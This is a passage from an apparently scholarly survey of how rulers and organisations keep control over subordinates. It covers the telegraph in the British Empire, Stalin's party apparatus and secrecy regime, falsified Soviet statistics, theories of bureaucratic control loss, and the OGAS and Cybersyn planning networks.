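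The economist John Quiggin, commenting on a blog post by Farrell (2007), *Cooley on Nexon/Wright on Empires*, objected that Rome and Britain claimed to apply one set of rules throughout their empires. He has a point about their claims, but separate bargains may still describe how such empires operated. The claims matter because a colony can appeal to them when it finds that its own terms are worse.

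The theories disagree most about decline. Motyl, who builds on the political scientist Karl Deutsch, argues that the hub-and-spoke structure decays on its own. Everything has to pass through the hub, which gradually becomes overloaded and poorly informed, while the colonies keep more of their resources. This decay is slow, and the empire usually collapses only after an outside shock. Galtung expects no such decay. He thinks the structure could outlast formal colonies, because fast communication would let elites in different countries coordinate without governors. For Nexon and Wright, an empire becomes vulnerable when colonies form ties with one another or the capital loses control of the intermediaries.

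Administrative reforms after 1782 gave the Spanish crown a larger share of colonial revenue and left less for local elites. Citing work by Chiovelli and colleagues, Myerson argues that these elites then had less reason to defend the empire when the French invaded Spain in 1807. Overload alone therefore can't easily explain the end of Spanish rule in America. The new states mostly followed the boundaries of the old audiencias, or regional courts. Myerson attributes this to the trust that had grown between each court and the towns around it, which linked subordinates within each region.

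### What the telegraph changed

In the early nineteenth century a letter from London to Calcutta took about five months by sailing ship. Steamships cut this to about a month, and after 1870 a telegram could arrive the same day. Cables reached Australia in 1872 and South Africa in 1879. The capital could now answer a governor's question before he acted, though faster messages would not relieve a capital that was already overloaded.

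The telegraph's first major effect was within India. When Indian soldiers mutinied at Meerut and took Delhi in May 1857, signallers in Delhi telegraphed a warning north. Two days later, British officers at Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments to stop the revolt from spreading. They could act before those men joined in because officers could pass news to one another faster than the soldiers could.

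London also gained a firmer hold on the viceroy, its chief official in India. In 1875 Lord Northbrook passed a tariff law without first consulting ministers. Lord Salisbury, the minister responsible for India, objected strongly, since the telegraph had removed the usual excuse for not consulting them. After further quarrels, including one about Afghanistan, Northbrook resigned and left in 1876. In 1904 Francis Younghusband, who had led an expedition to Lhasa, imposed a treaty on Tibet that went beyond his instructions. London reversed part of this by having the indemnity cut by two thirds and giving up the long occupation meant to secure its payment.

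Two wars in 1878 and 1879 allow a rough comparison of governors with and without the telegraph. Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner in South Africa, wanted to break the Zulu kingdom, and the telegraph cable did not yet reach him. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary, told the prime minister that he could not control Frere without a telegraph and was not sure he could with one. Frere sent the Zulu king an ultimatum that the king could not accept, and British troops invaded in January 1879, against the cabinet's wishes.

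Lord Lytton, Northbrook's successor in India, did have a telegraph. In September 1878 ministers told him to hold back a mission to Kabul until they had heard from Russia, but he sent it to the Khyber Pass anyway, and the Afghans turned it back. The cabinet had to choose between a public humiliation and a war it had hoped to avoid, and in November it chose war. Hicks Beach's doubt was therefore justified, because a governor who creates a crisis can leave London with only one acceptable choice, however quickly the news arrives.

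A governor could also use the cable to press his own case. In May 1899 Alfred Milner, the high commissioner in South Africa, telegraphed a long argument for intervention in the Transvaal, comparing the British subjects there to the helots, the serfs of ancient Sparta. The government published it the next month, and by October Britain was at war. Ministers had received Milner's view quickly, but they had few other people in South Africa to ask.

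Historians disagree about how far these changes moved power to the capital. In *Under the Wire* (2003), David Paull Nickles finds that the telegraph reduced the independence of diplomats and strengthened foreign ministries, although he gives examples of envoys who resisted. John Galbraith argued in 1960 that disorder on the frontier kept drawing governors into conquests London did not want. He was writing mostly about the decades before the cables, but the cases of Lytton and Frere suggest that governors were still tempted after the cables arrived. Deep Kanta Lahiri Choudhury's *Telegraphic Imperialism* (2010) stresses how often the system in India spread errors and panic. In 1908 its signallers went on strike, and they could coordinate over the government's wires even though their offices were hundreds of kilometres apart.

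Judging by these cases, the telegraph gave London the most control over matters that could wait for an answer, such as a tariff or the terms of a treaty. It helped much less when the governor could push events along faster than London could reply.

### Why a ruler may let his supporters meet

Keeping subordinates apart also harms the ruler, because isolated supporters have little reason to trust his promises. Myerson's 2008 model of a leader who deals with each captain separately shows how great this harm can be. The example here uses his numbers, rescaled for three captains.

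The leader has a revenue of 36 a year while he rules. A challenger appears once every five years on average, and fighting one costs each captain 20. Everyone discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. With n captains against a challenger's m, the leader wins with probability

p = n^1.5 / (n^1.5 + m^1.5).

A captain will fight only if his expected pay after a victory makes up for the cost of fighting. This requires at least 5/p a year for as long as the leader stays in power, where p is the chance of winning. Three captains win 84 per cent of the time against challengers with one captain each, so each needs about 6 a year. Against challengers with three captains, they win half the time and each needs 10.

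Between battles, the leader can stop paying a captain. The cheated captain leaves, but if the captains never communicate, the others don't know that their side has become weaker and go on serving for the same pay. With k captains still paid y each, the leader's expected income, discounted to the present, is (36 − ky) / (0.25 − 0.2p), where p is now the chance of winning with k captains.

| Captains he still pays, out of three | Value to him if challengers have one captain | Value to him if challengers have three |
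|---|---|---|
| 3 | 220 | 40 |
| 2 | 235 | 89 |
| 1 | 200 | 119 |
| 0 | 144 | 144 |

Against weak challengers, a leader with three captains does best by quietly dropping one. The captains can work this out, so they won't believe a promise to keep all three. They would believe a promise to keep two, because he would lose by cheating either one at their required wage of 6.8. But two captains give him a smaller force than he would like, and just before the battle for power his prospects are worth 162, when they would be worth 185 with three.

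He can get the third captain by letting them meet. If they all see each other regularly, cheating one means losing all three, and the middle rows of the table no longer apply. He then chooses between 220 and 144, so he pays everyone. The captains' ability to share information is worth about 23 to him, even though they might turn against him.

When a leader faces challengers with three captains, letting his own captains meet isn't enough to make his promise to pay them believable. Paying everyone is worth only 40 to him, but he could get 144 by cheating them all and keeping the whole revenue until the next challenger arrived. Nobody would fight for him on those terms, and he can't win power without captains. His promise becomes believable only if the captains can remove him as soon as they lose confidence in him, because cheating them would then be worth nothing. Myerson calls this arrangement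 a strong court and shows that competition between leaders tends to make one necessary, because leaders who accept it can raise larger forces than a leader who keeps his supporters apart.

Cosimo de' Medici seems to be a counterexample, since his isolated supporters came out for him when he needed them. But the model allows an isolated leader to keep some supporters if his rivals are weak, and the oligarchs who failed to turn up for Rinaldo were weak. Florence was also small enough that a family Cosimo had cheated could have told half the city within a day, even without marriage ties to his other supporters. A governor in Lima or Calcutta had a harder time making his grievance known.

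The model also assumes that the leader will eventually need people to fight for him willingly. An established ruler can sometimes rule by fear instead, by making his courtiers suspect each other so much that none dares to complain. Myerson gives Ivan the Terrible and Stalin as examples. He regards them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them, because people who had foreseen how such a man would treat them would not have helped him to power.

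## The Soviet party apparatus, 1922 to 1991

When Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, he could frighten very few people. His job was to run the Secretariat, an office that prepared papers for the party's leaders, sent out their decisions and found people for vacant posts. By law, elected councils called soviets held power in every town and province, and ministries ran industry and the railways. From December 1922 the Soviet Union was a federation of republics, each with its own government. These bodies kept their offices and duties for most of the next seventy years, but the party made their important decisions.

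The party could control other institutions because its members held the leading positions in them. Party members in a soviet or a trade union formed a group that had to vote as the local party committee had decided, even if some of them had argued against the decision. A provincial soviet might therefore debate a budget that the party committee had already settled. The republics had separate governments but shared one party. Ukraine's Communist Party was a branch of the party in Moscow, so Ukrainian ministers took orders from the same few men as ministers in the other republics.

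The Politburo, the party's ruling committee of about ten people, could not have done the ministries' work itself. In the early 1930s it had an immediate staff of only 230 specialists, and ministries and state committees often drafted its decrees, according to *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the archives that opened after 1991.

### The secretary and his papers

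The Danish historian Niels Erik Rosenfeldt spent three decades researching how Stalin's office handled secret documents. Zakharova (2009) reviews his 1,150-page study in *Niels Erik Rosenfeldt, The “Special” World*. A secret department sent local leaders extracts from the Politburo's minutes. The leaders had to return the extracts within about a week, destroy any copies and never refer to what a secret resolution said. The secret apparatus grew from twelve employees in the early 1920s to about a hundred by the end of the decade.

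In 1934 a new office, the Special Sector, officially took over the most sensitive papers. It was headed by Stalin's chief assistant, Aleksandr Poskrebyshev. Each regional party organisation also acquired a special sector, whose head became the personal assistant to the first secretary, the region's party leader.

Everything addressed to Stalin, including letters from ordinary citizens, went through Poskrebyshev, who read hundreds of documents a day and summarised them. Rosenfeldt calls him a gatekeeper and rates his influence above that of Stalin's closest colleagues in the Politburo. This is hard to verify, because proof that Poskrebyshev wrote a summary does not show that it changed Stalin's mind. From the mid-1930s, Stalin also used informants abroad, such as the writer Ilya Ehrenburg, to learn things his diplomats had not told him.

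Because the papers came to him first, Stalin could settle most questions before the Politburo discussed them. A minister would talk to him and then send a draft decision. Stalin went over it with his assistant, corrected it and passed it to the Politburo or the government for approval, or simply had someone telephone the people concerned. The Politburo met weekly in 1929 but only once in the second half of 1937. Its members kept much of their formal authority but had very little real authority. They still had to sign Stalin's decisions afterwards, so they shared responsibility for them. On Rosenfeldt's account, they gave way partly out of fear and partly because Stalin knew more about the questions than they did.

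### Lists of posts, and how Stalin rose

From 1923 the party drew up lists of posts that nobody could fill without its approval. The lists, and the people who held those posts, became known as the *nomenklatura*. The Central Committee, the larger body that formally elected the Politburo, kept the list of the most important jobs, such as ministers and provincial party secretaries, and lower committees kept lists of lesser ones. Soviets still elected their chairmen and ministries still appointed factory directors, but a party committee had already approved each candidate.

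Many historians have explained Stalin's rise by his control of party appointments. Robert Daniels described this control as a circular flow of power. The Secretariat placed the provincial secretaries, who picked the delegates to party congresses. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which kept Stalin in office. James Harris, in his 2005 chapter "Stalin as General Secretary", objects that the Secretariat could not choose people for their loyalty to Stalin, because it had thousands of posts to fill and knew little about the candidates. Harris thinks provincial secretaries backed Stalin because he protected them from local rivals, and that they could have withdrawn their support.

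Rosenfeldt gives the secret apparatus much more weight, and wrote his book partly to answer historians who doubt that it mattered so much. Oleg Khlevniuk's *Master of the House* (2009) shows Stalin still having to win over his Politburo colleagues in the late 1920s, which suggests that he had not yet packed the party with his own men. Gregory and Harrison report that Stalin courted the regional leaders on the Central Committee and used their support to remove his last rivals in 1929 and 1930. He offered them a programme of industrial investment that promised their regions almost unlimited money. The Secretariat gave him regular dealings with these men, which his rivals lacked, but he seems to have won their support more through the promised investment than through his authority over them.

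Once Stalin had won the struggle for power, he made all the top appointments himself. In 1937 and 1938 he had most of the regional leaders arrested, including many who had helped him to power. But he could not choose everyone. The party's appointment lists eventually covered something like a million posts, and most of the people in them owed their jobs to bosses well below him, who expected their loyalty in return.

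### Several reports on the same factory

Even the men Stalin trusted tended to side with whatever institution he put them in charge of. Sergo Ordzhonikidze pursued dishonest managers as head of the party's control commission, then defended them once he was minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich had watched over transport spending for the party, but as soon as he became transport minister he asked for more rails.

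Stalin therefore needed reports from people who did not run what they reported on. Gregory and Harrison argue that he used Gosplan, the state planning commission, mainly for this purpose. A minister who reported a failure was admitting his own, while Gosplan's leaders could keep Stalin's trust just by being honest. The economic department of the security police also reported on some of the same matters, and party officials reported separately to the party. A manager could hide a bad quarter only if each of them missed it or kept quiet.

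Factories and ministries responded by giving the checkers as little information as possible. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that ministry plans were too incomplete to use. Ministries withheld figures on grounds of national security, and often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while giving their own factories harder ones. Honest reporting also made enemies. Nikolai Voznesensky, Gosplan's chairman, was a favourite of Stalin's until 1949, when other leaders turned Stalin against him. An audit followed, and Stalin had Voznesensky shot. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013) reports that many secret papers were missing, and that 33 documents Gosplan's records listed as destroyed turned up at the home of an official in its secret department.

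The centre also had difficulty controlling the information that its subordinates shared with one another. The system had no formal links between regions, ministries or factories, but the plan contained so many mistakes that managers had to trade with one another to fulfil it. Stalin put up with much of this trade because production depended on it, but he required regional leaders to get permission before visiting Moscow and forbade factories to keep agents there. He also encouraged rivalry between the army and the arms industry, which might otherwise have lobbied him together.

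In the mid-1930s, regional leaders in the Urals kept local critics and Moscow's investigators away by protecting one another. The party rewarded informers in order to break up such groups, and the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 destroyed the one in the Urals. But Moscow also gave the police arrest quotas, and in some places officers had to obtain a fixed number of confessions a day, so, like the Qianlong emperor's governors, they reported the guilt their ruler expected to find.

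All of these channels sent information to the same few leaders. In the 1930s the Politburo recorded between 2,300 and 3,500 decisions a year, some of them about vegetable prices in Moscow. One meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda. In September 1933 Stalin told his colleagues that their paperwork was piling up to his chest and that they should decide for themselves. A few weeks later he scolded them for not following his allocation of tractors. They had good reason to send him everything, since he could not blame them for a decision he had made himself.

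### Who might read what

A Politburo resolution of 1927 allowed officials to see secret material only if they absolutely needed it. Between 1930 and 1941 the government published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones. Over 5,000 of these were so secret that only a handful of people knew of them. The rules on secrecy were especially secret, so officials sometimes had trouble finding out what they were supposed to enforce.

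Every state agency and enterprise had a "first department" that held its classified papers, staffed by party members and supervised by the security police. The police, known from 1954 as the KGB, also decided which employees could see those papers. Lezina (2020), in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, shows how these clearances affected careers and filtered out people the authorities considered politically undesirable. Even a good engineer could not take a management job without the right clearance, so the KGB could veto promotions in institutions it did not run.

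Harrison cites a vetting refusal rate of about 7 per cent in Soviet Lithuania in 1973 and again in 1981. That figure may understate the effect of vetting, because a director who expected a refusal would have had little reason to nominate the candidate. In *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, Harrison and Zaksauskiene suggest that vetting may have kept talented people out of good jobs, though they argue that the economic system was designed to limit the damage.

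### Secrecy and what a state can do

Each time a secret document changed hands, the sender recorded it in one ledger and the recipient in another. Important offices counted their secret papers every month, and at least two officials had to sign when an office burned any. Harrison compares this paperwork to a turnover tax, which a business pays on every sale, though the paperwork raised no revenue. An order sent to every province required this paperwork hundreds of times.

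The records of secret documents were also secret, so officials had to keep records of the records. Suppose that every 100 secret documents require 34 ledgers, inventories and receipts. Those 34 would require about 12 more, those 12 about 4 more, and so on. In the end about 52 documents, or 34 per cent of the total of about 152, would exist only to keep track of other documents.

Harrison found that 34 per cent of the surviving management files from 1954 to 1982 in the Lithuanian KGB's archive dealt with keeping track of secrets, more than any other task. In 1973 the Lithuanian KGB sent or received 1.3 million secret items, or about 1,000 for each employee. For comparison, London's police spent about 5 per cent of their budget on routine paperwork in the mid-2000s, and the American departments that classify the most documents spent the equivalent of about 3 per cent of their relevant staff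 costs on protecting secrets in 2010.

These comparisons are rough because the Lithuanian figure counts files and the others count money. The Lithuanian share could be too low, since officials seem to have burned most of the ledgers. But the KGB probably kept more secrets than a civilian ministry did, and Harrison (2017) says in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that it is uncertain whether one third is typical of the Soviet government.

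Harrison, in *Secret Leviathan* (2023), weighs these drawbacks against what the rulers gained. He thinks a little secrecy makes a state more capable because it keeps out opportunists and troublemakers. Beyond some point, more secrecy makes the state less capable but still makes the rulers safer. A ruler who cares about his safety will always go past that point. Near it, a little more secrecy barely reduces the state's capacity, so he keeps adding secrecy until the further loss of capacity matters to him as much as the further gain in safety.

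Åslund's 2023 review of the book questions the first part of this argument. The Nordic countries have had very open governments since the eighteenth century, and their states are among the most capable in the world. He says Harrison never shows that a little secrecy helps. Åslund accepts the rest of the argument, and his objection doesn't affect the Soviet case, because Stalin's state had far more than a little secrecy.

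In 1947 Stalin unexpectedly made it a serious crime to disclose a state secret by accident, which gives Harrison something close to an experiment. The locations of labour camps were secret, but a camp could hardly buy food or sell timber without disclosing its location. Officials who had routinely shared such details now feared prison for doing so. They put their effort into protecting themselves, and business slowed for a time before recovering.

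Secrecy eventually kept information from the leaders themselves. Under Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, most members of the Politburo were not allowed to see the defence budget. By the 1980s, not even the top leaders knew what the country really spent on arms, according to *Secrecy and the Soviet state* (2023), a summary of Harrison's argument. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to negotiate honestly about disarmament but could not give the true figure because nobody could find it.

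### A census nobody wanted and meat that did not exist

In January 1934 Stalin told a party congress that the population had reached 168 million. The census taken on the night of 6 January 1937 counted 162 million. Much of the gap came from the famine of 1932 and 1933, which had killed millions of people and which the government had never admitted. More than half the adults also told census takers that they believed in God, after almost twenty years of official atheism.

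Catherine Merridale's "The 1937 Census and the Limits of Stalinist Rule" (1996) describes what happened next. In September 1937 the government declared the census defective and suppressed the results. The police arrested the statisticians in charge, and those shot included Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical office, and Olimpii Kvitkin, who had directed the count. The census had given Stalin an unwelcome but fairly accurate figure, and by punishing the people who brought it to him, he made sure that their successors would look for a more favorable one. A new census in 1939 produced a total of about 170 million, which demographers now believe officials had inflated.

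Most officials had less dramatic reasons to distort the figures, and some had no need to. Gregory and Harrison mention an aircraft factory whose managers were reprimanded for poor work in 1934 and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan. The plan was set in rubles, so bad aircraft counted toward it as long as they were priced high enough.

The best-known case of falsification comes from Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow. In January 1959 its first secretary, Aleksei Larionov, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in one year. Nikita Khrushchev, the party's leader, was delighted and had the promise published in *Pravda*, the party's newspaper. To keep the promise, farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took animals from private households and bought meat in neighbouring regions. Officials also issued receipts for animals that had never left the farm. In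 December Larionov reported success and received one of the country's highest honours.

The fraud collapsed mainly because Ryazan was running out of livestock. In 1960 it delivered about a sixth of what Larionov had promised for that year, and he died that September, reportedly by suicide. Moscow had enough channels to check his figures, but Khrushchev had staked his reputation on them, and few officials would have wanted to be the first to tell him they were false. In 1961 the government made inflating the figures in plan reports a crime punishable by prison.

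### What Moscow conceded to the regions

To fake the deliveries, Larionov needed farm chairmen, local party secretaries and procurement officials who trusted one another not to talk. Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk's *Substate Dictatorship* (2020) explains how regional leaders built such networks from the 1940s to the 1970s.

A first secretary spoke for the party in his region, but many of the officials around him had other superiors. The director of a big factory answered to a ministry in Moscow, and the police chief answered to his superiors in the police. These separate lines of command gave Moscow its parallel reports, but they also meant that the first secretary could not simply give everyone orders. He therefore promoted young or poorly qualified people over their seniors, knowing they would depend on him, and kept compromising information about others in reserve. He could also try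 to have anyone who still resisted expelled from the party, which usually ended that person's career.

Moscow tolerated these networks as long as the region met its targets and stayed quiet. The bargain was least secure under Stalin, who had Leningrad's leaders shot in 1950 after deciding that they had become a faction. Khrushchev replaced many first secretaries in the early 1960s, after the Ryazan scandal. Brezhnev left them in office for years and often chose a local man to succeed them, whereas Chinese emperors and Spanish kings had preferred outsiders who owed nothing to the province. In return for this greater security, Brezhnev expected first secretaries to respect seniority and avoid scandals.

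The non-Russian republics had more autonomy. Their leaders could favour their own nationality in appointments and had some freedom over language and culture, while a second secretary, usually a Slav, monitored them for Moscow. Sharaf Rashidov led Uzbekistan from 1959 until he died in 1983. Investigators later concluded that officials there had reported several million tonnes of cotton that were never grown, and that Moscow had paid for them.

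When Gorbachev replaced Kazakhstan's long-serving Kazakh leader with an outsider from Russia in December 1986, crowds rioted in the republic's capital. In 1990 the party gave up its legal monopoly on power. The republics still had the parliaments and ministries that the party had controlled, and their leaders had local supporters. By the end of 1991 all fifteen republics were independent states, and several had their former party chief as president.

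## Theories of lost control and the first computer plans, 1945 to 1973

In the 1930s, while the Politburo in Moscow was setting vegetable prices, economists elsewhere were arguing about whether a planning board could run an economy efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought it could if it had enough information. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have enough. Lange and Lerner were his main targets, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025). Over the next twenty years, other writers reached similar conclusions about dictatorships, government departments and large companies.

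### Knowledge that does not fit in a report

A committee of experts can master scientific knowledge, but Hayek thought most economic decisions also depend on local knowledge. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty. By the time a ministry learned of the empty space and decided how to use it, the ship would probably have left.

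Hayek also argued that statistics leave out much of this knowledge. To produce a total, an office has to count items that differ in quality or location as if they were the same. A report that a province has 500 tonnes of coal may be accurate and still mislead a planner if 200 tonnes are stuck behind a broken bridge. Hayek concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

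That man also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices could provide. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know about the mine, and nobody has to order them to save tin.

Hayek's problem would remain even if every factory manager were honest, because managers could not write down everything they knew in time for it to be useful. Hayek's solution works only where there are prices, and a judge or a police chief has no price to guide him. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could weaken the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot by turning much of their knowledge into data that a head office can own.

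Karl Deutsch, whose work Motyl later used in his theory of empires, applied a similar argument to dictatorships in "Cracks in the Monolith" (1954). A regime that wants to act with a single will has to settle disagreements between its parts in one place. If a few leaders decide everything, they become overloaded and make late or careless decisions. If they bring in more people, those people have to agree with one another. If they delegate, the officials they empower may build their own followings. Deutsch therefore expected such regimes to loosen or break up over time.

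Soviet history fits this fairly well, from the Politburo's overloaded agendas to the regional networks under Brezhnev. But the Soviet Union lasted another 37 years, and Deutsch had no measure of how much overload a regime could bear. His later book *The Nerves of Government* (1963) suggests one reason an overloaded regime might last. In it he described power as "the ability to afford not to learn", since a powerful ruler can make other people suffer for his mistakes.

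### Why reports get worse on the way up

Gordon Tullock, an economist and former American diplomat, added self-interest to the problem in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). In his account, the typical official wants promotion, which depends on pleasing a superior, so he reports what the superior wants to hear. As Haeffele and Hobson explain in *Inside Leviathan*, supervisors in an office without profits or losses have little to judge people by and may promote flatterers.

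Even honest officials have to shorten what they receive. If each of six officials in a chain passes on half of what reaches him, the person at the top gets one sixty-fourth of the original. This does little harm if they keep the right parts, but they may not know what the person at the top needs. Tullock concluded that governments should attempt fewer tasks that require close coordination from above.

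Anthony Downs, an economist and consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied how hierarchies distort both the reports going up and the orders coming down. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs 1964), he argues that officials reinterpret orders to suit themselves when turning them into instructions for their subordinates. In a hierarchy with many levels, the leaders may receive an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions, while much of what the lowest officials do is unrelated to the leaders' goals.

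*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs 1967) states a law of diminishing control, under which leaders have less control over an organisation's actions as it grows. It also states a law of counter control, under which subordinates try harder to evade control when their superiors try harder to impose it. Soviet ministries that sent Gosplan incomplete plans behaved as this second law predicts.

Downs lists several remedies. A leader can give two offices overlapping responsibilities, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, or consult people outside the organisation. He can skip the middle levels and talk directly to the people doing the work, or require reports in a fixed form that leaves little room for rewording. He can also correct for a known bias, for example by assuming a factory could produce a fifth more than its manager admits. The manager may then understate capacity even further,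 and an honest manager ends up with an impossible target.

The Yongzheng emperor's secret letters gave him overlapping sources of information and a way around the middle levels of the bureaucracy, but they also led to a new body, the Grand Council. This fits another of Downs's laws, that an attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create a second one.

### How large a hierarchy can grow

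Williamson (1967) turned these ideas into a formal model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes the model in detail. The model builds on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed stories or drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and the drawing changed from an owl to a cat.

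Let α (alpha) be the share of a superior's intention that a subordinate carries out, and n the number of levels. The share that survives from top to bottom is

αⁿ⁻¹,

because an intention has to pass through n − 1 steps. Control loss is the rest, 1 − αⁿ⁻¹. If α is 0.9, about 59 per cent survives five steps. If α is 0.99, about 95 per cent does. Williamson's α covers both the superior's poorer information and the poorer instructions that result, and it is below 1 even if everyone shares the same goals.

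The number of steps depends on the span of control, s, the number of subordinates each manager supervises. If each manager supervises ten people, two steps are enough for 100 workers. If each supervises five, three steps are needed, but managers have more time for each subordinate. If α is 0.9 in the first arrangement, 81 per cent survives the two steps. The second arrangement preserves more only if the extra attention raises α above about 0.93.

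Suppose s is 10, and a worker who does exactly what the top wants produces goods worth 2 after the cost of materials. Workers earn 1, and managers at each level earn twice as much as the people directly below them. If α is 0.9, the firm's results are as follows.

| Steps from top to workers | Workers | Intention that survives | Value of output | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 18 | 12 | 6 |
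| 2 | 100 | 81% | 162 | 124 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 1,458 | 1,248 | 210 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 13,122 | 12,496 | 626 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 118,098 | 124,992 | −6,894 |

The firm should stop at four steps. Beyond that, output keeps growing, but the firm pays full wages for work that contributes less and less to its goals. A related Econlib article about experts in bureaucracies argues that leaders may reasonably accept some distortion, because a larger organisation gathers more information in total even though less of it arrives intact.

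If α rises to 0.99, the same firm remains profitable for 46 steps. That many steps would take far more workers than there are people on Earth, so control loss no longer sets a practical limit on the firm's size. A modest improvement at each level can therefore allow a much larger hierarchy, which helps explain why planners were interested in computers.

The model treats the top's intention as correct, so it counts a loss even when a branch manager ignores a foolish order because he knows the town better. It also leaves out lateral information and the remedies that Downs recommended, and it assumes that nobody corrects mistakes in the chain. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring could correct errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. This is true of a single chain, but a superior who has two copies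 made by different people can compare them and correct some of the errors.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz also objected in 1978 that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think a mathematical critique from 1981 refuted this argument.

Their own simulation lets control change over time. A superior who is slightly misinformed asks slightly wrong questions, so the answers are less useful and she becomes more misinformed. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, and they conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. But in an earlier version, the answers got worse only in proportion to the questions, and control never collapsed. They considered that version unrealistic and made distortion grow faster as understanding declined, so their conjecture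 depends heavily on how distortion is assumed to grow.

### A network for the Soviet economy

In an essay published posthumously in 1967, Lange returned to his argument with Hayek. He now thought that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second and that the market looked old-fashioned by comparison. Such a computer would solve the problem of calculation, but someone would still have to supply it with accurate figures.

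Soviet engineers had already proposed a way to collect them. In 1959, according to Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the army computer scientist Anatoly Kitov wrote to Khrushchev proposing that military computers also be used for civilian economic planning. His superiors were furious at the idea of sharing their machines, and he lost his post and his party membership.

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea. Cybernetics is the study of how machines, living things and organisations use information to control themselves. Glushkov estimated in 1962 that, without reform, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow about fortyfold by 1980. He proposed a national computer network, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS. About 20,000 computer centres in factories and offices would send data on supplies, production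 and labour to some 200 regional centres linked to a main centre in Moscow. Plans would travel back over the same lines.

OGAS was only partly a hub-and-spoke network. Moscow would decide who could use it, but authorised users could then contact each other without going through Moscow. A factory short of steel might find a supplier directly, as managers were already doing unofficially.

Glushkov expected the network to cost at least 20 billion rubles over fifteen years and to earn back several times as much. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected economic figures, did not want a new body taking over its work and spent years rewriting his plan. Gosplan had its own claim to the data. Many managers had reason to fear a system that would reveal their hidden stocks, and economists who favoured market reforms thought the money would be better spent elsewhere.

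On 1 October 1970, Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo. Brezhnev and the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, said he had seen computers in Minsk that switched on lights and music in henhouses to make the hens lay more eggs, and suggested that simple uses like this were enough. He reportedly warned Kosygin in private that the finance ministry would undermine the network if the statistical administration ran it. The Politburo approved more computer centres but put off the national network.

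Ministries and factories built many computer systems during the 1970s, but most could not exchange data with one another. Glushkov kept campaigning for the network until he died in 1982. Peters blames its failure mainly on rivalry among ministries. Much of the detail comes from Glushkov's own recollections, and he had reason to blame his opponents. Computers were also scarce, and the telephone system was poor. Still, the ministries had reason to resist, because much of their real authority came from information that the network would have shared. A working network would not have stopped officials from sending false reports like those from Ryazan, and the reports would have reached Moscow faster.

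### Chile's telex machines

Chile tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970, and his government soon took over so many companies that it had trouble managing them. Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes how Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Their system became known as Cybersyn.

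Each factory was to send Santiago a few figures a day on matters such as output, raw materials and absent workers. It would send them by telex, a network of machines for exchanging typed messages. Staff in Santiago would enter the figures into a mainframe, a large shared computer, which would check for changes too large to be chance.

Beer compared three quantities. Actuality was what a factory produced, capability was what it could produce with its existing resources, and potentiality was what it could produce if it removed its bottlenecks. Suppose a mill makes 60 tonnes of cloth, could make 80 now and could make 100 without its bottlenecks. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75, and its "latency" is 80/100, or 0.8. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.6. Productivity reflects how well the mill uses its existing resources, and latency reflects how much it might gain from investment.

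If a figure changed sharply, the computer centre was to warn the factory first. If the factory didn't fix the problem within a set time, the warning would go to the officials responsible for that industry, and eventually to the development corporation. Beer intended this delay to protect the factory's autonomy. It also helped the centre, because officials who received every warning would soon have been as overloaded as the dictators Deutsch described.

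Beer seems to have been sincere, but the protection depended on the people running the system. All the figures went to Santiago, and a later government could have shortened the delay or ended it. Beer wanted workers to help describe how their own factories operated, but Medina found that the engineers mostly worked with managers and technicians. Critics in Britain, including some on the left, warned that the system could serve a controlling government just as well.

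The telex network was the most useful part. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, joined by shopkeepers and professionals, and nearly stopped the movement of goods. Officials used the telex machines to find out where supplies were short and which trucks were still running, exchanging about 2,000 messages a day. This helped the government survive the strike, but it relied on people reading and answering messages and hardly needed the statistical program.

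The rest of the system was less complete. By May 1973 it included about a quarter of the nationalised companies to some degree, but figures often arrived late and some managers saw little use for them. The team had also built a prototype operations room with seven swivel chairs, where officials could press buttons in the armrests to call up charts, many of them made by hand. On 8 September 1973 Allende ordered the room moved to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. Soldiers later dismantled the room, and the new military government imprisoned Flores for three years.

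## Formal models of information and authority, 1982 to 2011

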